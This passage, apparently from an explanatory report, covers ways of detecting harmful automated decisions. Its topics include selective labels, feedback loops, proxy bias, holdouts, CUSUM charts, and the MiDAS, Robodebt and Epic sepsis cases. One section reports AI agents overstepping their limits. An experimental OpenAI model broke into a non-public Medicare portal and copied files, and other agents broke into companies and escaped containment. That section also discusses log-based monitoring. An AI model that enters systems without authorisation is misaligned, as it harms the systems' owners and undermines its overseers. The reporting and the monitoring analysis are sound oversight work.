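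The firm knows how the contracts it kept turned out, so it can work out what would have happened if the machine had cancelled more of them. But it doesn't know how the cancelled contracts would have turned out, so it can't work out the effect of cancelling fewer, which is the change that would have made it money.

Doctors have known about a version of this problem for decades. When only some patients get the definitive test for a disease, estimates of how well doctors or models detect it can be wrong. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which studies predictions of heart disease, traces this "verification bias" to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. It also cites a 2023 study that found judging a model only on patients whose outcomes are known can substantially distort estimates of its performance.

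According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), if the decision-maker knew more than the records contain, selective records may narrow the answer to a range but not to a single figure. A single figure requires assuming that nothing outside the records links the choice of cases to their outcomes, and that every kind of case had some chance of being decided either way.

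The first assumption is easier to defend for a machine than for a judge, because who is sitting in the courtroom can't affect a machine's decision. But the second assumption fails when a machine uses a fixed cut-off. The machine cancels every contract above the cut-off, so no similar contract survives for comparison. Judges disagree about similar defendants, and Lakkaraju and colleagues use that disagreement to compare people with algorithms. A firm that replaces many inconsistent managers with one consistent program loses this source of evidence.

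### Decisions that create their own evidence

Some decisions also produce misleading records that seem to confirm them. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied programs that use past crime records to decide where to send police. Officers discover crime only where they go, and what they discover is added to the records the programs use for their next decisions.

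The simplest version of their model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day, the program draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. The goal is to divide the officer's time in proportion to the crime in each area.

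Suppose a visit finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. The officer should spend 52.4 per cent of his days in B. Instead, the share approaches 100 per cent. If n is an area's number of balls and λ its crime rate, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is:

n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

Each area gains balls at a rate proportional to its crime rate multiplied by the number of balls it already has in the urn. Each extra ball for B therefore leads to more visits to B, which add more balls for B. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the officer's time settles at a random split that depends on the balls the urn held at the start, and the program never detects that the rates are equal.

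Tossing a coin each morning would put the officer in B half the time, which is much closer to the goal. The program is therefore counter-productive by its own standard. Yet its records seem to support it, because nearly all the newly discovered crime is in B.

Real systems usually also use crimes that residents report, which are recorded wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues show that such reports weaken the loop without removing it. The remaining error can be small: if reports match the true crime rates and make up half the weight of the data, then by their formula the officer is in B 53.6 per cent of the time, about one percentage point too much. But they consider it generous to assume that reports match the true rates, since reporting varies by type of crime and by area. When they simulated PredPol, a commercial program, with data from Oakland, it seemed prone to runaway feedback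 even with many reports. These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they don't show how often the loop occurs in real police forces.

Feedback and selective labels can also combine. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which a range of models accepts only one kind of applicant, and everyone accepted succeeds. The decision-maker sees only successes and learns nothing about the other kind of applicant.

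In medicine, a prediction can come true because doctors acted on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the patients who don't benefit and turns away those who would.

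In an invented example, a hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When it treats everyone, 60 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast ones survive for six months. Under the new policy, 60 and 20 survive. The standard measure of how well a model separates the two outcomes is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, although 20 more patients have died. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

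A model's accuracy can also fall because the model helps. If a warning of high risk leads doctors to give a treatment that works, some patients who were predicted to die survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the patients it gives a 30 per cent chance of an outcome go on to have it. In their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it hasn't improved treatment. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or they change treatment only for patients to whom it makes no difference.

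In this deliberately simple setting, the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. The researchers ran simulations with plausible values but used no patient data, so their results show that accurate models can do harm, but not how many do.

### The measure departs from the goal

The firm's goal was profit, but its manager watched the failure rate because it was easy to measure. A measure that stands in for the goal is a *proxy*. The best-known study of a proxy going wrong in an automated decision is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. American health systems were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a proxy for how ill the patient would be.

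Because access to care was unequal, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Suppose two people have the same heart condition. One sees a specialist every few months and costs $8,000 a year, while the other has no specialist nearby and costs $3,000. The algorithm can predict both costs perfectly and still rank the second patient as less in need of help. The researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

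Chicago Booth reports that the researchers considered cost a reasonable choice on some level, because sicker patients tend to cost more. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Testing how well the algorithm predicted costs wouldn't have revealed the bias.

Whether these decisions were counter-productive depends on the stated goal. If the goal was to help the patients with the greatest need, the decisions were counter-productive, because predicting illness was possible and would have served that goal better. If a health system had said it only wanted to find its most expensive patients, the algorithm worked as intended, and the objection is to the goal. An organisation that never writes its goal down can switch from one goal to the other when someone complains.

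Later work suggests that the problem is widespread. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* says that algorithms that predict the wrong thing are "far more common" than algorithms trained on data from an unrepresentative group of people. This judgement comes from the cases its researchers worked on, not from a survey. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that organisations rarely measure the outcome they ideally want.

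When an algorithm predicts a proxy for the goal, a new fact can improve the prediction and make the decision worse. The distance to the nearest specialist, for example, would help an algorithm predict costs but would push the second heart patient further down the list. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* therefore challenges the widespread view that a risk score should use all the information available, though that view is reasonable when the algorithm predicts the goal itself.

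A poor proxy can also make good reviewers look bad. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) object that researchers often judge people working with models by how well they jointly predict the recorded label, although people commonly reason about something broader. If a patient is sicker than her bills suggest, a nurse who overrides the patient's score is serving the goal, but a test that compares the nurse's choices with later costs would count the override as a mistake.

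### Harm that appears late or elsewhere

A decision's benefits may appear at once in the accounts of the people who made it, while its costs appear a year later in someone else's. The bottle factory's owner at least bore the losses himself, even if he learned of them too late. In a large organisation, the people who could change a rule may never hear about the harm it causes.

Something close to the contracts example happened at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans. In March 2025, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, built an AI tool to find contracts that the VA could do without. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and found that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It assessed each contract from roughly its first 2,500 words, and it valued more than a thousand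 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

The VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts by June. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device that researchers used to develop better cancer treatments. The engineer and the VA both said that people reviewed the contracts before cancelling any, so the machine's flags may not have determined which ones were cancelled.

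The saving from such a cancellation is easy to record. If the device breaks down months later and delays research, nobody counts the delay against the saving. The engineer had instructed the tool to spare contracts for direct patient care, but experts told ProPublica that doctors and nurses can't look after patients without extensive support. In a later ProPublica report, a lawyer at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compared the knock-on effects of cancelling even one contract to falling dominoes.

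Outsiders had trouble checking the cancellations. ProPublica reported that two senators said a VA list of cancelled contracts was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies". The reporting doesn't prove that the cancellations were counter-productive, because it doesn't compare what the VA saved with what it lost. Harm to veterans' care would count as a loss, since the VA said it was checking that each contract benefited veterans and was a good use of public money.

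Harm is also harder to trace to its cause when it appears long after the decision. By the time a research project falls behind, the hospital may have lost staff and changed its budget, and either could be the cause.

### Why irreversible decisions are harder to judge

With a reversible decision, people can sometimes try both options on the same case. In Holland's example, someone turns a light switch on and off to see whether it controls a lamp. This relies on two assumptions. Temporal stability means the result of each option doesn't depend on when someone tries it. Causal transience means trying one option doesn't change the case enough to affect the result of the other. A light switch normally satisfies both, but a pupil who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course doesn't, because she can't then take the standard course as if she had never studied the new one.

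The second assumption fails when a decision is irreversible. If the firm suspends a contract for a week, it can resume the work and see how the contract turns out. If it cancels the contract, the customer signs with a competitor and the firm never learns how the contract would have turned out.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that occur only if the decision-maker accepts the case. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a later test might reveal which. If a bank rejects a loan application, there is no repayment or default to discover.

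When an outcome never occurred, researchers may have to rely on opinion. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predicting recovery in neurological patients, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery anyone can observe. The researchers asked experts to guess what would have happened in the uncertain cases, and describe these guesses as imperfect but clinically meaningful. However, the experts may share the beliefs behind the original treatment decisions, and their guesses would then tend to confirm those decisions.

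The firm can still compare different cases by sparing some contracts that the machine would have cancelled, and so learn that its rule loses money. But it can't reinstate the contracts it cancelled before it found out. If an agency learns the same way that its rule for removing children from their families does more harm than good, it will already have harmed some of those families permanently. A decision that comes up only once, such as how to respond to Petrov's satellite alarm, has no other cases to compare it with.

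## Methods for detecting counter-productive decisions

The firm with 10,000 contracts could have learned that its rule lost money without cancelling any of them. It could have let the machine list the contracts to cancel, kept them all, and waited to see how the listed ones turned out. The manager could then have worked out that cancelling them would have cost $1.2 million. Engineers call this silent running, or shadow mode. The machine receives real cases and records what it would decide, while the existing process still makes the actual decisions.

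### Before the machine decides anything

Silent running suits this firm unusually well because its existing process keeps every contract, and a cancelled contract is known to earn nothing. In other cases, a silent run shows only how things turn out under the existing process. If a hospital's program recommends a drug that the doctors don't give, and the patient gets worse, the hospital still doesn't know whether the drug would have helped. Similarly, if the firm's managers had already been cancelling contracts, a silent run would not show what those contracts would have earned, which is the selective-labels gap again.

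A silent run, in which staff don't see the machine's output, catches many simple faults, such as a program that misreads a date or raises more alerts than a ward could answer. It can't show how staff will behave once they see the output, and it has to last until the outcomes are known. If a bad contract takes a year to fail, the firm has to wait a year, and if the machine is good, the firm loses a year of the benefit. That delay is often worth accepting when the decisions can't be undone.

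An organisation that doesn't want to wait can try to estimate a new rule's results from old decisions, which statisticians call *off-policy evaluation*. Simply averaging the old results gives the wrong answer if the old process favoured some kinds of case. The standard correction gives each old case more weight the less likely the old process was to treat it that way:

V = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

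Here n is the number of old cases. For case i, xᵢ is what the decision-maker knew, aᵢ is the decision taken, and rᵢ is the result. The probability of taking that decision in such a case is p under the old process and π under the new rule. V is the estimated average result of the new rule.

Suppose the firm's managers used to decide on risky contracts themselves. They kept 80 per cent of those from established customers and 20 per cent of those from new ones, and the firm now wants to know what keeping all of them would earn. Its records cover 100 risky contracts, 50 of each kind:

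| Customers | Contracts | Kept | Successes and failures | Total earned | Total ÷ chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 50 | 40 | 36 and 4 | $176,000 | $220,000 |
| New | 50 | 10 | 5 and 5 | −$20,000 | −$100,000 |

The 50 contracts that the managers kept earned an average of $3,120. This average overstates the profit from keeping risky contracts because it includes four times as many established customers as new ones. The weighted sum is $120,000, or $1,200 for each of the 100 contracts.

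The method fails if the managers never kept a new customer's contract, because p is then zero for those cases and the records contain none to weight. Software may not warn anyone. If it adds up the cases it has, it reports $220,000 ÷ 100, or $2,200, a plausible figure that leaves out half of the contracts. Very small probabilities are also a problem. If the managers kept new customers' contracts 1 per cent of the time, each one they kept would count a hundredfold, and a single failure would lower the estimate by $10,000 per contract.

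The probabilities of the past choices also have to be right, as they are when a computer made those choices at random and logged the odds. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2011) applied a related method to records of this kind from Yahoo's front page, and it closely predicted how rules for choosing articles performed with live visitors. Managers don't log odds, so someone has to estimate them from the files, and the estimates will be biased if the managers acted on something the files leave out.

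Before an organisation trusts an evaluation based on past records, it has to check that the old process sometimes made the decision being evaluated. Drastic decisions are the least likely to appear in those records. For example, an agency that has never cut off a family's benefits without a caseworker's visit has no records of what happens when it does.

### Releasing a machine in stages

When a machine starts making real decisions, the simplest precaution is to give it only a few. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike then said it would send such updates to a small group first, which would have revealed the same fault on far fewer computers.

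Staged release limits harm only if the pause between stages is longer than the time it takes to detect the harm. Suppose a firm lets its machine cancel contracts in one region in January and adds another region each month. It will reach the twelfth region before anyone knows how the contracts cancelled in January would have turned out, so the stages won't have limited the harm.

A region that has the machine may differ in other ways from one that doesn't, perhaps because the managers chose their best office for the trial. Choosing at random which regions get the machine avoids this problem.

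### Holdouts

A *holdout* is a randomly chosen set of cases in which the machine's decision is not applied, so that the outcomes can be compared. The firm could keep a random sample of the flagged contracts. Each one earns $6,000 with a probability of 0.7 and loses $10,000 with a probability of 0.3, so the average is a gain of $1,200. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around the average, is 16,000 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about $7,300.

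That spread is six times the average, so a small holdout can't settle whether the rule loses money. The usual 95 per cent interval around the average of n contracts is:

average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation / √n)

With 50 contracts and an average of $1,200, the interval runs from about −$800 to $3,200, so the manager couldn't rule out that the cancellations were right. For the interval to exclude zero, the sample would need at least about 144 contracts, which is (1.96 × 7,332 / 1,200)².

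Even with 144 kept contracts, their average will fall below $1,200 by chance about half the time, and the interval will then include zero again. The firm needs roughly 290 for a four-in-five chance of a clear answer. It can manage with this few because it knows that a cancelled contract earns nothing. If both options had uncertain results with the same spread, it would need about four times as many cases in total, divided equally between the two.

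In this example the holdout makes money, because the firm earns an average of $1,200 on each contract it spares. If half of the contracts the machine chose to cancel would have failed, each spared contract would have lost an average of $2,000, and a holdout of 144 would have cost $288,000. A manager who is confident in the machine will be tempted to save that money by skipping the holdout, but he would then have no way to find out if his confidence was misplaced.

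### When nobody can decide by lottery

Random assignment is easiest to defend when informed people honestly disagree about which option is better, a condition that the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman named "clinical equipoise" in 1987. Whether it is defensible also depends on which decision is withheld. An agency that spares a random tenth of accused claimants from a fraud penalty loses a little money and can still impose the penalty later, but penalising people at random would be indefensible. Withholding a warning about a dangerous infection could kill the patient if the warnings work. Taking a child into care and leaving the child at home can both do permanent harm, so no decent agency would choose between them at random.

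When there are too few places for everyone, a lottery may be the fairest way to allocate them anyway. In 2008 Oregon could afford to offer public health insurance to only some of the low-income adults on its waiting list, so it drew names. *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2012) then compared the people whose names were drawn with the rest. A milder option is to randomise only the borderline cases. The firm might hold out contracts whose predicted chance of failure is close to the break-even point of 37.5 per cent, where a mistake costs least. That would test the cut-off, but not the machine's decisions on contracts with a very high or very low predicted chance of failure.

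Sometimes a lottery is impossible. The decision may come up only once, or the law may entitle every claimant in the same position to the same treatment. One case may also affect another, as when a program that times the traffic lights at one junction sends the queue to the next.

### Adding up small excesses

A holdout that the firm ran last year doesn't show that the machine is still working this year. To notice a change, someone has to keep watching, and monthly figures jump about so much that a small, lasting deterioration is hard to see. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy for factories in 1954, the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It adds up the excess of bad outcomes over an allowance and never lets the total fall below zero:

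S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − r)

x_t is the number of bad outcomes in period t, and r is the allowance, usually set halfway between an acceptable level and an unacceptable one. S starts at zero, and the chart signals when it passes a threshold, h.

Suppose the firm has switched to the better rule, under which half of the flagged contracts would have failed, and keeps ten flagged contracts a month, chosen by lottery. A kept contract that succeeds was flagged wrongly. The firm expects five wrong flags a month among the kept contracts. If the machine's performance returned to its old level, there would be seven, so the firm sets r at 6 and h at 5.

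| Month | Wrongly flagged, out of ten | Change (x − r) | Running sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | +2 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | +1 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | +2 | 6 (signal) |

No single month here is strong evidence of a problem, because a machine working as expected would still produce eight or more about one month in 18. But four bad months in a row push the sum past the threshold. With these settings, a false alarm would occur about once in 500 months of normal operation, and a lasting shift from five to seven would take about six months to detect. Lowering h would trigger the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms.

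The six months are in addition to the time a contract takes to succeed or fail. The chart can also miss losses if the manager enters the wrong data. If the manager had entered the failure rate among the contracts that the firm kept, S would have stayed at zero while the firm lost $1.2 million.

### MiDAS

Many organisations do none of this, and learn of harmful decisions from the people hurt by them. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency is a well-documented example. In October 2013 it began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to decide whether people who had received unemployment benefit had committed fraud. MiDAS looked for conflicts between claimants' and employers' reports. According to the claimants' account in the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, it then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, and could record fraud against anyone who didn't answer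 within ten days. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. The state seized tax refunds and wages to collect it (*Michigan to settle 2015 UIA false fraud case for $20M*, The Detroit News, 2022).

A large share of the errors came from the way the agency averaged wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, so the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. Suppose someone earned $7,800 in six weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Averaging gives her $600 in each of the 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden seven weeks of work. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of the reversals in one large batch of cases to this practice, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

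Claimants could spot the fault first because they knew when they had worked. They sued in 2015, and FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) mentions a series of reports by the local television station over the previous year. But each claimant saw only her own case, and many didn't learn of it in time. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) says the state auditor found that the agency had failed to give people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal before the deadline. The auditor also found that only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that were appealed were upheld.

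An agency that loses 92 per cent of its appeals has strong evidence that something is wrong. But each successful appeal corrected only one case without changing the rule, and MiDAS kept deciding cases without human backup until 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology. That was 22 months after the system started.

The official error figures need some care. In 2016 the state reviewed part of the automated cases and found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. A full review followed in August 2017. The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives its results for people who had never appealed:

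| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 reversals in 62,784 cases, or 70 per cent. Dale (2023), the agency's director, still cited the earlier figure of 93 per cent in a letter to the state's auditor general. The rate was lower in cases that went to an investigator. Staff may have caught some of the errors, but the program may also have referred a different kind of case to them.

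Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. In such a case, asking for the money back could be right even though the accusation and the penalty were wrong.

Redress has been slow. The agency promised more than $20.8 million in refunds after the 2017 review. The Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue for damages in July 2022, and a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began. An earlier ruling had limited the case to people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015. MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that this left 8,205 people eligible, out of an initial estimate of more than 40,000 affected, and that 3,206 of those eligible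 filed claims.

### Robodebt

Australia made the same mistake with averages on a much larger scale. A federal scheme known as Robodebt, piloted in 2015 and expanded in 2016, looked for welfare overpayments. Its program spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$13,000 in half a year of work and claimed benefits in the other half appeared to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported nothing. She then owed a debt unless she could prove the program wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, whereas the program sent out about that many letters a week.

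Government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services in December 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averaging didn't comply with the law, according to the July 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal the rulings or change the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't learn of them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated the scheme in 2017, and the commission found that officials had misled his office about the legal advice.

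No one put the warnings about MiDAS together. Officials who could have stopped Robodebt had the decisive warning from the start, so the problem had arguably been detected before the first letter went out, but they took nearly five years to act. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, days before it conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt had no legal basis.

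In 2021 the same court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, then a further A$475 million in September 2025. The scheme was meant to save billions, but by the commission's figures it had cost about A$565 million more than it saved, so it was counter-productive by its own stated goal. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debts.

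### What an overturn rate can show

The share of decisions that tribunals overturn, which managers often use to judge a decision system, can understate the system's errors. In Michigan, people appealed in 4,955 of the 67,739 fraud cases, so tribunals could have overturned at most 7.3 per cent of the fraud findings. The review reversed about 70 per cent of the findings that people had not appealed.

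Dividing by the number of appeals instead doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on who appeals. Take two invented agencies that each make 10,000 decisions, with a tribunal that always gets the answer right:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 5,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 100 (20%) | 100 (2%) |
| Appeals against right decisions | 95 (1%) | 95 (1.9%) |
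| Share of appeals that succeed | 51% | 51% |

Agency B is wrong ten times as often as Agency A, but nobody could tell this from its appeals. Its letters may be so confusing that hardly anyone answers them. Similarly, the number of appeals can fall because decisions have improved or because the letters have become more confusing.

An auditor can fix this at little cost by drawing a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed and having someone decide them again with fresh information. In Michigan, 100 cases would have been enough. With a true reversal rate of 70 per cent, such a sample would almost certainly have given an estimate between 55 and 85 per cent within the program's first few months, instead of in its fourth year. The reviewers need information that the machine lacked, because a clerk who repeated the quarterly averaging would have confirmed nearly every mistake.

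### The Epic sepsis model

Auditors can also test the machine itself on cases its developer has never seen. Hundreds of hospitals were using a model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 but had published little about how it obtained those figures.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 stays in the University of Michigan's hospital system. The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, it would have raised an alert for 18 per cent of all stays, and only 12 per cent of those alerts would have been for patients who had sepsis. It missed 67 per cent of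 the 2,552 sepsis cases. The model identified only 183 of the patients whom doctors failed to treat promptly, the group for whom an alert might have helped most.

Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model to the hospital, as it advises customers to do. In 2022, according to the health news site STAT, Epic overhauled the model, changing its definition of sepsis and recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. Epic also reduced the model's reliance on orders for antibiotics, which was a serious weakness because doctors place these orders when they already suspect an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found that the original model did no better than chance when they left out predictions made after doctors had begun to act on their own suspicions.

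The study needed only one hospital system's records to find a problem that hundreds of buyers had missed. Any of them could have found it by running the model without showing its predictions to staff. However, the study measured how accurate the predictions were, not how they affected treatment. Treatment can get worse even when a model is accurate, and an inaccurate model does little harm if staff ignore it.

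### Agents' logs and the Medicare portal

The software that runs an AI agent can save each command and its result, so there is usually a record of every step. Somebody has to read this action log for it to be useful, but a reader can use it to answer questions that no tribunal could. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it found a way into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and copied internal files.

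Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents released to the Australian parliament:

| Date (2026, eastern Australian time) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
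| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |

Some accounts put the access on 18 June and the discovery on 11 August, probably because it was still the day before in America.

The log existed from the first day, but OpenAI did not read it until August, after an unrelated scandal in July, when agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, led it to search through what it described as billions of earlier runs. OpenAI could have changed the model's training from August, but only Services Australia could repair the portal, and it did not learn of the problem for another month. OpenAI had sent its warning to an address meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

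Like OpenAI, Anthropic read its logs late. After finding that its own models had broken into three companies' systems, it said that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, according to ARY News' *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (2026). People may also notice warning signs and not act on them. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

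No staff could read billions of runs, so another program has to read them first and pass the suspicious ones to people. This kind of review looks at completed work, unlike a check that approves actions beforehand. It is difficult because bad runs are rare. Suppose one run in 100,000 includes an unauthorised access, and the reviewing program catches 90 per cent of those but also flags one harmless run in 1,000. In a billion runs it would flag 9,000 bad ones and about a million harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A narrow trigger, such as unexpected contact with the internet, helps. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that OpenAI's strategy chief told a parliamentary committee that an alarm now sounds when a model in testing makes such contact, and that the company had been able to report another improper access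 to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare access. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested these claims.

A log review is also only as reliable as the people who report its results. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. By the end of the month, the company's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Services Australia checked what it had been told against its own logs, which is the right response to a report from the party that caused the incident.

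Reporting an incident helps others who might have the same problem. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Many of them may not have noticed the activity themselves. The Australian government said in November that it would make such reports compulsory, but the review behind the announcement only asks officials to consider a duty to report and sets no date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

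### The methods compared

| Method | Speed | Main blind spot | Use when decisions cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | As slow as the outcomes, but before any harm | Results of decisions that the existing process never takes; how staff will react | High, because the machine's decisions have no effect yet |
| Off-policy evaluation | Days, if good records exist | Anything the old process never tried or didn't record | High where the records cover the decision, which is rare for drastic ones |
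| Staged release | Fast for faults that show at once | Harm that appears after the next stage has begun | Moderate: it limits how many people an error reaches |
| Randomised holdout | Months or more, with hundreds of cases | Rare disasters; one-off decisions | Moderate: it spares the held-out cases and can stop a bad rule, but can't help those already harmed |
| CUSUM chart | Several periods after a change | Harm that the charted figure leaves out | Moderate: it shortens a run of bad decisions |
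| Appeals and complaints | Weeks to years | People who don't know, can't appeal or give up | Low for the person affected, unless the decision waits for the appeal |
| Audits of random cases and outside validation | Weeks, once someone orders them | Errors that the auditor shares with the machine | High before purchase, low afterwards |
| Review of action logs | Seconds to months, depending on who reads them and when | Effects outside the log; rare events among many false alarms | Low for a single fast action, higher for harm that builds up over many steps |
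| Incident reports | Days to months | Incidents that nobody notices or discloses | Low for the first victim, useful for the next |

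## How much a short track record proves

A machine's *track record* is the successes and failures people have observed for a stated version in stated conditions. A clean record is good evidence about the kinds of decision that make up most of it, but weaker evidence about irreversible decisions, which are usually only a small part. An organisation that has checked its machine's decisions for a year and found no harmful errors will still be tempted to let the machine act alone.

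Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions taken by its customers' AI agents were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that has taken 10,000 actions without a known error has taken only 80 irreversible ones. The other 9,920 show that it can do things like read files and save drafts, but they are weak evidence about whether it will delete the wrong database.

### The rule of three

If the agent gets each irreversible action wrong with probability p, and the actions are independent, the chance of n actions in a row without an error is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

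(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is 0.03 per cent for all 10,000 actions and 3/80, or 3.75 per cent, for the 80 irreversible ones (3.7 per cent without the approximation). An agent that gets one irreversible action in 27 wrong would have a one-in-twenty chance of producing this record.

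The bound is the highest error rate the agent could have without its record being surprising. The true rate could be zero. To lower the bound to one in 1,000, the agent would need to take 2,995 irreversible actions without an error. If 0.8 per cent of its actions are irreversible, that means about 375,000 actions in all.

An owner can't tell from a record of 80 irreversible actions whether to stop reviewing the agent's irreversible actions. The record is compatible with a true error rate of either 3.7 per cent or 0.1 per cent. With the costs from the earlier review example, a reviewer would be worthwhile at the higher rate if she caught more than about 21 per cent of the errors. At the lower rate, even a perfect reviewer would cost more than she saved.

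Even 3.7 per cent may be too optimistic. If 78 of the actions were emails and two were deletions, the bound for deletions alone is 78 per cent. If the agent took the 80 actions in eight sessions, and one wrong assumption would have spoiled a whole session, the owner has only eight independent trials and the bound is 31 per cent. And if people discover only half of the agent's errors, the bound roughly doubles, because the agent may have made errors that nobody noticed.

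### How far a driverless car would have to drive

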